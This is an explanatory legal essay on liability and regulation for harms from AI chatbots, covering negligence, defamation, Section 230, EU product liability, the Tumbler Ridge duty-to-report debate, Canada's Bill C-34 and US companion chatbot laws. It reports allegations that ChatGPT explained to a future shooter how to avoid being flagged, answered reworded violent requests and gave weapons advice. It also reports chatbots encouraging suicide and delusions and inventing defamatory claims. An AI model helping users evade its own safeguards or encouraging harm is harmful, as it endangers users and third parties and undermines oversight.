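In England, a claimant must have a recognisable psychiatric illness to recover damages for mental suffering. The classic authority is *Hinz v Berry* (1970), in which a woman across the road saw a car crash into her family as they picnicked, killing her husband and injuring several children. Lord Denning explained that the law gives no damages for grief or sorrow, but does compensate a psychiatric illness that the defendant's wrong caused. Mrs Hinz had become severely depressed and kept her award of £4,000.

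The Supreme Court of Canada dropped the need for a psychiatric diagnosis in *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017). A trial judge had awarded $100,000 to a man whose friends and family testified that his personality had changed after a road accident, although no expert had identified a psychiatric condition. The Supreme Court restored the award. It held that the disturbance must be serious and prolonged and go beyond the ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears of life. The harm must also be foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude. The claimant in *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), who developed a major depressive disorder after seeing dead flies in a bottle of drinking water, failed to meet this requirement.

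American states differ on when someone can recover damages for negligently caused distress. Florida's "impact rule" generally requires a physical impact, or distress that produces physical injury, while California is more generous to some direct victims of serious distress. Plaintiffs who claim that the company acted intentionally avoid some of these limits, but they must show that its conduct was outrageous. Reason reports that, even though a child had died, Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct did not meet that standard.

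The suits that lawyers bring tend to involve severe injuries. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Few lawyers would work for a share of the damages if the user had lost two years of evenings to a chatbot but had no illness or physical act to point to.

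One reason for a high threshold is that people often distress one another without being careless, for example by ending a relationship or writing a sad novel. Another is that courts cannot easily test a claim of unhappiness. The Canadian approach addresses the second problem by looking at how someone's life has changed. It does less about the first, because a chatbot that people enjoy may isolate some of them even if its developer was not careless.

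### Bad advice and lost money

Chatbot advice can also cause physical injuries, which are easy to recognise. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He still has to prove that the advice caused the embolism.

Suppose a chatbot gives a shopkeeper the wrong tax rules, and she pays a penalty of several thousand pounds. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because she has lost money without any injury to her body or property. Negligence law usually compensates such a loss only when the adviser took on responsibility for the advice and the claimant reasonably relied on it.

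*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case that opened this route, also shows how a disclaimer can close it. An advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss, but the agency lost its claim because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". Chatbot companies put similar disclaimers on their products. The passenger who won against Air Canada was in a better position than the shopkeeper, because he had asked the airline's own chatbot about the airline's fares.

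A disclaimer does not always protect the company. A court could find it unfair to a consumer, or decide that advertising that promised expert help outweighed the disclaimer. There is no settled rule on when it is reasonable to rely on a general chatbot, and each widely reported error arguably makes reliance less reasonable.

### False statements about a person

Defamation law protects reputation, so the claimant does not need a bodily injury or an illness. But the claimant lost in the leading American ruling on chatbots, *Walters v OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement.

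The Georgia court gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any damage. On the first point, the journalist had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received repeated warnings, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog).

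The ruling on fault may matter more in later cases. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable merely for operating ChatGPT, and so was not a negligence standard. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the decision as suggesting that developers who reduce errors and warn users clearly can defeat such claims.

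The plaintiff in *Walters* had an unusually weak case because the only reader did not believe the statement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a lawsuit alleging that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge has not decided whether Google is liable, but the case may establish how the law treats a false answer that many people see and some believe.

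### Cases that end before the merits

In the United States, a defendant can sometimes end a case before anyone examines duty, causation or damage. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A judge can apply it based on the complaint alone, before the claimant has obtained any internal documents. According to Fortune (2025), AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts this way in 1997, and Facebook defeated a terrorism-related lawsuit in 2020.

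Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer only if somebody other than the company provided it. A developer might argue that the model only recombines other people's text, but Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* finds this argument hard to sustain when the model writes something new. The law firm adds that Section 230 has not been central to the few tort suits that individuals have brought against AI companies. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, said in 2023 that it would not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates.

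Courts have mostly ruled on related questions rather than on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own false statements. Federal judges in California protected X's use of generative AI to moderate posts, but held that Section 230 might not cover AI that enhances or revises advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. If a court did extend the protection to such statements, a libelled person would have no recourse "against anyone", since no human wrote the words, the law professor Eugene Volokh said in a remark quoted by Reason.

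Arbitration clauses in many American terms of service require users to take any dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court, without a jury and without joining other claimants. The arbitrator usually decides in private, and courts rarely overturn the result. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

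Minors can often cancel contracts, so an arbitration clause may not bind a child. Parents suing over a child's death may still be bound, even though they never accepted the terms themselves. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2013 that a nursing home resident's arbitration agreement bound his estate and heirs in a wrongful death claim.

### When a state sues

State attorneys general have not agreed to an AI company's terms of service, and consumer protection laws let them challenge deceptive business practices without proving that a particular user was injured. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely under these laws. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then made a new filing aimed at OpenAI's development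 work (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

Eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite encouragement of suicide and delusions, but also poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking, and the last two would be hopeless as private negligence claims. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit probably gives other claimants a model to follow, whether or not it succeeds. The states can seek penalties and court orders against OpenAI, but a win would not necessarily compensate the people hurt.

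### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has settled by legislation much of what American courts are arguing about. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Four features matter most for chatbots:

- **Software is a product.** This includes AI systems, whether they run on a phone or in the cloud.
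- **Psychological injury counts.** Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health.
- **Companies must disclose evidence.** Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Courts can presume what is too hard to prove.** When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

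A French family suing over a teenager's suicide could seek the conversation logs and the company's safety tests, which Garcia's lawyers could have obtained only if her case survived a motion to dismiss. The presumption of causation is less certain to help. It suits claimants who cannot explain how a model works, but the hardest question in a suicide case is why a person acted, and a court might decide that lawmakers did not have that kind of complexity in mind.

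Under the Directive, courts must also presume a defect if a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Few mandatory safety requirements apply to a companion chatbot outside the AI Act's high-risk tier, so its users will seldom benefit from this presumption.

The distinction between a product and its ideas remains in the Directive, whose preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company may argue that its answers are information too. The claimant would reply that software generated the advice, and software is now a product.

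Under the Directive, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude the liability that does arise.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for fault-based claims, which the product rules do not govern. It would have helped claimants sue businesses that use AI as well as those that make it, for any damage that national law already recognised. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce one. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

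The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal matters less to chatbot users than to someone like a rejected job applicant. The directive's presumption would have linked a company's carelessness to its chatbot's words, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the words caused the injury. The directive also would not have created any new category of damage. A rejected applicant might have used the presumption to show that an employer's careless oversight produced a bad decision.

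### A claimant with real losses and no claim

Lawyers can test how these rules fit together on an invented case. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has had them do this with AI scenarios. In a variation on the earlier example, the divorced man with the companion chatbot loses his friends and his job but does not become depressed. His doctor finds him lonely and short of sleep but diagnoses no disorder. He had already begun turning down invitations before he installed the app, which came on the market after 9 December 2026.

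| Jurisdiction | Claim | Element that fails |
|---|---|---|
| England | Negligence | Damage: he has no recognisable psychiatric illness, and his lost salary is pure economic loss |
| Canada, outside Quebec | Negligence | Causation: a judge might accept that his isolation was serious and prolonged, but he cannot show that it would not have happened without the chatbot |
| European Union | Product liability | Damage: he has no medically recognised injury to his health, and lost earnings alone do not count |
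| Florida | Negligence and product liability | Damage: he has suffered no physical impact or physical injury |

In Florida he might recover his subscription fees if the company had advertised deceptively, but not his salary. A diagnosis of depression would satisfy the damage requirement in England and the EU, but he would then face the same causation problem that defeats his claim in Canada. In Florida the diagnosis alone would probably not be enough.

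## What chatbot companies must do when they see danger

Some complaints against chatbot companies concern a failure to act. Suppose a company's software flags a user who writes about shooting people, employees read the conversation, and nobody calls the police. If the user then kills someone, the victims' families will ask whether the company had to act. This is the fifth question of the coverage test, and under older law the company usually had no duty to act.

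### Why the law rarely punishes a failure to act

In common-law countries such as Canada, England and the United States, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger or to report a crime that someone else is planning. In *Osterlind v Hill* (1928), a drunk man rented a canoe in Massachusetts, overturned it and clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help. According to the lawsuit over his death, the man who had rented it to him heard the shouts and ignored them. The suit failed because the defendant had no legal duty to help.

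One reason the law may not impose a duty to rescue is that it is hard to know whom to blame. If a hundred people watch a stranger drown, all of them have failed to help. A duty to rescue also restricts people more than a ban does, because it can require them to drop whatever they are doing. Some legal systems impose one anyway. Germany makes it a crime to withhold reasonable help in an emergency, or to know of a planned murder and not report it in time. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms requires people to help anyone whose life is in danger if they can do so safely.

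Common-law courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as that between parent and child. In *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), a drunk guest drove home from a party and paralysed a teenager in a crash. The Supreme Court of Canada described three situations in which a defendant may have a duty to act:

- The defendant draws people into an obvious danger that the defendant created or controls.
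- The defendant supervises or controls someone vulnerable, as a teacher does.
- The defendant performs a public function or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public, as a bar does when it serves alcohol.

The hosts of the party fitted none of these descriptions, so they owed the teenager no duty.

The best-known American exception concerns therapists. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable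 care to protect that person. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police.

Canadian law is less definite. In *Smith v Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal an accused man's plans to kill, although the man had described them in confidence to help his defence. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. It did not rule that the psychiatrist had to reveal the plans.

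### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canadians began to argue about whether chatbot companies have a duty to act when they see danger. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the future shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that the conversations included discussions of gun violence and that some safety employees wanted to alert the police. OpenAI later said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

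On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed eight people: the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five pupils and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The shooter then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack and later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to report, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*. The company also faces lawsuits over that failure.

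The contents of the accounts remained private until 24 September, when Mark Follman of the American magazine *Mother Jones* described conversations from both. He reported that ChatGPT had explained to the shooter why OpenAI flagged the first account and how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some violent requests but answered when the shooter reworded them. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covers an allegation published in November that the chatbot also gave practical advice about weapons.

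The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the *Mother Jones* article does not disclose its sources. Follman says he reviewed significant portions of the chat history. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

If the reports are accurate, they strengthen the families' case. A company that only learned of a danger can argue that it had no duty to step in. But if its product helped a user evade its safeguards, the families can base their claim on something the product did, and courts recognise a duty of care much more readily for acts than for failures to act.

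The families would still have to prove that a report would probably have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. OpenAI could argue that one more warning, eight months before the attack, would have changed nothing. The families could answer that police had returned the guns without knowing about the conversations. OpenAI has since changed its referral rules and says it would now report the first account to the police.

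### What Canadian law required in June 2025

Nothing in Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to call the police when it banned the account. Canada has no general offence of failing to report a planned shooting. An omission can be criminal negligence, but only if the accused already had a legal duty to act. A federal statute requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, but not threats of violence.

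Privacy law allowed OpenAI to contact the authorities. Canada's private-sector privacy statute lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or to the authorities when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that is about to happen. But the statute does not require disclosure in these cases, and therapists' professional rules do not apply to software companies.

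Canada also had no online safety law. Bill C-63, the proposed Online Harms Act, died in January 2025 along with the government's AI bill. In a June 2026 news release, the Government of Canada (2026) conceded that there was "very little that requires online services to prevent harm".

That left negligence, and according to JURIST it is uncertain whether a company has a duty to report under current law. The families' best argument is probably that OpenAI fits the third situation in *Childs*, because it runs a business open to the public and its employees knew about the account. OpenAI could reply that the people in danger were unknown members of the public, whereas the psychologist in *Tarasoff* could work out whom his patient meant to kill. It could add that a bar owner watches a customer get drunk, but OpenAI was judging a stranger from text. No Canadian precedent is close enough to settle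 the point.

### False alarms and private conversations

If a law required chatbot companies to report dangerous users, even very accurate software would mostly flag harmless people, because attacks are so rare. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag about 10,000 people who are not planning an attack, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

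These figures are invented, but any search for a very rare crime has the same problem. Human reviewers could discard most of the false alarms, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations. The number of people in distress is also large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

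A mistaken report can do serious harm. Armed police may turn up at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or a novelist may end up in a police database. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop telling it, or anyone, that they are thinking about suicide or violence. If a company can be fined for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, it will report whenever it is in doubt.

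In 2021 the Canadian government proposed rules under which platforms would monitor content and quickly report some of it to the police. University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist writes in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate* that critics said this would encourage over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. A duty to monitor could also face a constitutional challenge. The Canadian Charter protects people from unreasonable searches, and a company that searches conversations on the state's orders may count as part of the state.

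A narrower duty would apply only once an employee had read a conversation and concluded that the threat was serious. It would require no new monitoring and would resemble the therapist's duty, which also covers information the therapist already has. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers.

### Laws written for content that users share

Legislators had spent years on online safety laws, but designed them mainly for social media, where a harmful post can reach millions of people. Bill C-63 covered services whose main purpose was to let users communicate with one another by sharing content. As Geist points out, only the user and the provider normally see a chatbot conversation, so it has no audience for such a law to protect. The bill also exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The Department of Justice cited both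 limits in arguing that the bill respected the Charter.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar gap. It covers search engines, services that carry users' posts, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, says some chatbots fall into these categories. For example, if an app's users can create characters and publish them for others to talk to, the characters' messages can count as user content. A chatbot that searches many websites may count as a search service. The Act does not cover an app that offers a single artificial friend, with no sharing, web search or pornography, even if its users are just as attached to it.

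In February 2026, after the outcry over Grok's edited photographs of women, the British government promised to apply the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. It sought a power in the Crime and Policing Bill for ministers to amend the Act by regulations to deal with illegal content generated by AI. Parliament normally has to accept or reject such regulations as a whole.

The change addresses only what chatbots produce. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide may generate illegal content, but a bland reply to a user's plan for a shooting is probably not illegal, so the change would not require a company that learned of the plan to tell anyone.

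### McGill's proposal and Geist's

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians considered adding chatbots to a revised Online Harms Act. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill supported the idea. It argued in a brief that, in both the shooting and the Grok images case, American companies had made the safety decisions alone and no Canadian regulator could examine them. Canada was the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or an online harms law.

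The Centre wanted chatbot companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them, design products suitable for children and answer to an independent regulator. It warned against starting with a duty to report users to the police, because this would raise privacy and Charter problems and draw attention away from how companies design their chatbots.

Geist thought the Online Harms Act was the wrong law to extend to chatbots because doing so would mean removing its protection for private communication. He saw little difference between typing something into a chatbot and typing it into a search engine, a text message or an email. He proposed a separate law requiring companies to fully disclose their user safety policies and how they apply and enforce them.

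Both sides want companies to disclose their safety practices, and neither wants to begin with compulsory reports to the police. They disagree about whether a regulator should also judge the product's design. Geist's comparison with email is convincing for what users type but weaker for what the chatbot answers, because an email provider does not write replies. A regulator could test a chatbot's answers to invented users without reading anyone's private messages.

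Disclosure alone would also have had limited effect in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI could have published its threshold, applied it and still not called the police. But publication would have let outsiders criticise the threshold before anyone died.

### What Bill C-34 would change

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act, with separate rules for social media and chatbots, and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them.

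Under the bill, a chatbot service is an AI system that the public in Canada can use online and that holds adaptive, human-like conversations its maker has not fully scripted. It must also be capable of simulating a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. Unlike the EU's risk tiers, this definition depends on what the system can do rather than on the provider's stated purpose, so it could cover a general assistant like ChatGPT even if its maker never markets it as a friend.

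Operators of regulated chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly", which includes these requirements:

- **Harmful content.** The operator must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, such as material that incites violence.
- **Crisis protocol.** If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.
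- **Harmful behaviour.** The operator must reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, encourage violence or self-harm, or use manipulative techniques to build an attachment that may lead the user to withdraw socially.

The last requirement fits the divorced man's chatbot almost exactly. The Commission could enforce it without proving that he had become ill. He could complain to the Commission, but the bill gives him no compensation, and any penalty would go to the federal government.

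The provisions on the police are much weaker. Each operator would have to file a digital safety plan describing the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force. An operator with no criteria could apparently comply by disclosing that. The Commission would also issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP. These would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, a lower threshold than OpenAI applied in 2025. The guidelines would not be binding, but a court hearing a negligence claim might treat a company's decision to ignore them as evidence of carelessness.

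If the bill had been law in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to interrupt any conversation in which the shooter expressed an intention to kill. OpenAI would have had to disclose its referral criteria, but it could still have decided not to call the police.

The bill's crisis protocol directs users to a crisis service but does not send their conversations there. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* therefore overstates the protocol when it argues that conversations would be exposed to police review because the RCMP might count as a crisis service. The bill does contain a tension, however, because it does not require operators to search for harmful content, yet a chatbot cannot interrupt a suicidal user unless software checks what users write. The bill's exemption for private messaging does not extend to chatbots.

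A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying an order from the Commission, the maximum rises to $20 million or 5%. A company that proves it took due care has a defence.

Much of the bill's reach depends on rules that nobody has written. It would apply only to chatbots with more users than a threshold the government would set by regulation, and to smaller ones the government designates as risky. The law firm Gowling WLG counts at least 31 subjects on which the Commission could make regulations and at least 19 further decisions left to the government.

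The bill is not yet law. After a debate in October, the House of Commons sent it to the heritage committee. As of 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. The Commission would still have to be appointed and its rules written, which the government estimates would take 12 to 18 months or more, according to a Conservative MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

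### Companion chatbot laws in US states

American states have moved faster than Congress. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to create a duty of care towards minors. It notes that Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, filed for bankruptcy in October. An insolvent company may be unable to pay damages, which is a practical argument for rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

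California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first of these laws. Operators may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and they must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

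Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. It requires a similar crisis protocol but does more about emotional manipulation, banning techniques such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. The chatbot that told the divorced man it would miss him would be using such a technique, but the ban would not protect him because he is an adult.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Canada's Bill C-34 |
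|---|---|---|---|
| User threatens self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Interruption and referral to a crisis service |
| User threatens others | No specific duty | No specific duty | Interruption and referral; guidelines on notifying the police |
| Manipulative attachment | No general ban | Banned for minors | Operator must reduce the risk for all users |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users | Attorney general; users who lose money or property | Digital Safety Commission |

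Neither state law would have required OpenAI to do anything about a user who threatened only other people. California lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington instead relies on its consumer protection act, which requires an injury to "business or property". The state's courts have held that this excludes personal injury, so a family there would have to bring an ordinary negligence or product claim for a child's psychological harm.

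All these laws need a definition that covers an artificial girlfriend but not an airline's booking assistant. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game, and some voice-controlled speakers.

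The productivity exemption is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Read literally, it does not cover ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, because people don't use them only for work. Their makers could still argue that an assistant is not designed to meet social needs, and the argument would be stronger in a state whose law exempts any product *mainly* intended for productivity. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

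Canada could end up with the same exemption because Bill C-34 lets the government exclude systems that exclusively serve a purpose listed in regulations. JURIST reports that Geist is concerned the bill leaves officials to decide later how to distinguish companions from productivity tools. The word "exclusively" should keep ChatGPT covered by the law, since people also use it for conversation. A company could respond by offering a separate work version, but some employees would inevitably confide in that too.

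## Harms that privacy and discrimination law do not reach

Privacy and discrimination law depend on a particular person coming forward, as the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims did. The families may lose their lawsuits, but they were clearly harmed and can complain. Data protection law gives rights to living people identified by the data. Discrimination law protects people treated worse because of a listed characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. With some harms, nobody fits either description, so the answer to the last question of the coverage test, whether anyone is entitled to complain, is no.

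### Whose information the GDPR protects

The GDPR applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Pierre Dewitte examines this definition in a chapter of Smuha's *AI, Law and Policy* (2025). The information need not be private or even factual, since opinions and assessments count. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website operator's record of a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data, because German law gave the operator a way to obtain the visitor's identity after a cyberattack.

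The GDPR defines personal data so broadly that scholars have called it the "law of everything", but the definition has limits. It covers only information about living people, and it excludes anonymous information, which nobody could reasonably trace to a person. Dewitte warns that anonymity may not last, because people have re-identified many supposedly anonymous datasets by matching them with other sources.

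### Inferences drawn from other people's data

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published a study of more than 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and answered questions about themselves. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, a model that used only their likes could tell which was which 88% of the time. A company could apply such a model to the likes of a man who has never told anyone his sexuality. It could predict his sexuality from them only because other people had disclosed their own.

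Once a company attaches a prediction about a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, to a man's account, the GDPR applies. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a prediction about someone is similar. In 2022 the court held that even a spouse's name can be sensitive data, because it may reveal sexual orientation. The man could ask to see the prediction, and the company would normally need his explicit consent to make it.

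Someone can correct a wrong date of birth, but it is harder to correct an estimate that he is likely to miss loan payments. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued that data protection law gives people too little control over how companies evaluate them, and proposed making companies justify high-risk inferences. The EU Court of Justice has since narrowed the problem. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions apply.

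The word "identifiable" still excludes the general pattern behind the prediction. If a company builds a model from properly anonymous data, the man cannot object to the model or to the volunteers' choice to share their information. He has rights only when someone uses the model on him.

There is a good argument against regulating statistical patterns themselves. Doctors use research that began in 1948 with residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to estimate other people's risk of heart disease. Such research would be impossible if everyone whom a pattern might describe could veto it. Restrictions on the use of data can also conflict with free expression. In *Sorrell v IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. It therefore makes more sense to regulate companies when they apply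 a prediction to someone, and EU law already does much of this.

### Canada's Bill C-36

Canada's federal private-sector privacy statute covers "information about an identifiable individual". Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace that statute with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The new definition adds "information that is inferred about the individual", which would probably cover the results of AI analysis of someone's information, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). The current wording arguably covers inferences already, but the new words would remove doubt.

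The bill would also let people ask for an explanation of automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. They could then make their case in writing to an employee able to review the decision. But they could sue for damages only after the regulator or a court had dealt with the breach. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic, argues in *Bill C-36* (2026) that people should not have to wait for this before seeking redress.

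Anonymised information would remain outside the law. An earlier bill required that nobody could be identified "by any means", whereas C-36 requires only that there be no reasonably foreseeable risk of identification in the circumstances. The government would fill in the details by regulation, and Geist (2026) points out in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that these regulations will determine how much information falls outside the law. A shop could anonymise its customers' records, train a model on them and sell the model, and the Act would not govern the general patterns the model had learned.

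In a memo, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that Canadian law cannot deal with collective harms while it protects only identifiable information. It favours covering all "human-derived data", a term it takes from the law professor Teresa Scassa. That would be difficult to reconcile with free expression. In its Charter review, *Bill C-36* (2026), Department of Justice Canada gives the bill's restriction to personal information as one reason its limits on commercial speech may be justified.

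None of this is law yet. The bill was at second reading in late July and MPs had not begun to debate it, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The bill depends on Bill C-34, which is still in committee, to create the commission that would enforce it. Geist expects the new privacy rules to take effect in 2030 or 2031, because the government must set up the commission, which must then hire people who understand privacy.

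### Groups that only an algorithm defines

Suppose an employer's hiring software finds that people who apply after midnight tend to leave their jobs sooner, and ranks them lower. Twenty other employers use the same software. All twenty-one reject a man who always applies after midnight, and he does not know why.

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, says in Al Jazeera's *Canada’s Bill C-36 tackles AI privacy. Is it enough?* (2026) that a model trained on anonymous data can disadvantage a category of people "without pointing at a named individual who can complain". The rejected man can at least be named, and the GDPR may entitle him to an explanation if software alone made the decision. But the reason he received would be one that discrimination law allows.

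Discrimination law comes closest to covering an applicant who is disadvantaged for applying for jobs at night, but its list of protected characteristics excludes him. EU employment law covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the Court of Justice has refused to add others. In *Kaltoft* (2014), which concerned a Danish childminder, it held that obesity was not a protected characteristic in itself, although its effects could amount to a disability. The Court would be even less likely to add applying for jobs at night.

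Wachter wants the law to protect such groups. Her argument in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. Discrimination law has traditionally protected characteristics that people cannot change, or should not have to change, especially those with a history of oppression.
2. Algorithms sort people into groups that do not match these characteristics, such as dog owners or video gamers, or into groups for which no human concept exists.
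3. People often cannot see these groups, understand them or control whether they belong to one, and the groups may change before anyone can adapt.
4. Membership is therefore immutable in practice, even when the underlying behaviour is easy to change.
5. It can keep people from important goals such as a job or a loan, which is one of the harms that discrimination law exists to prevent.

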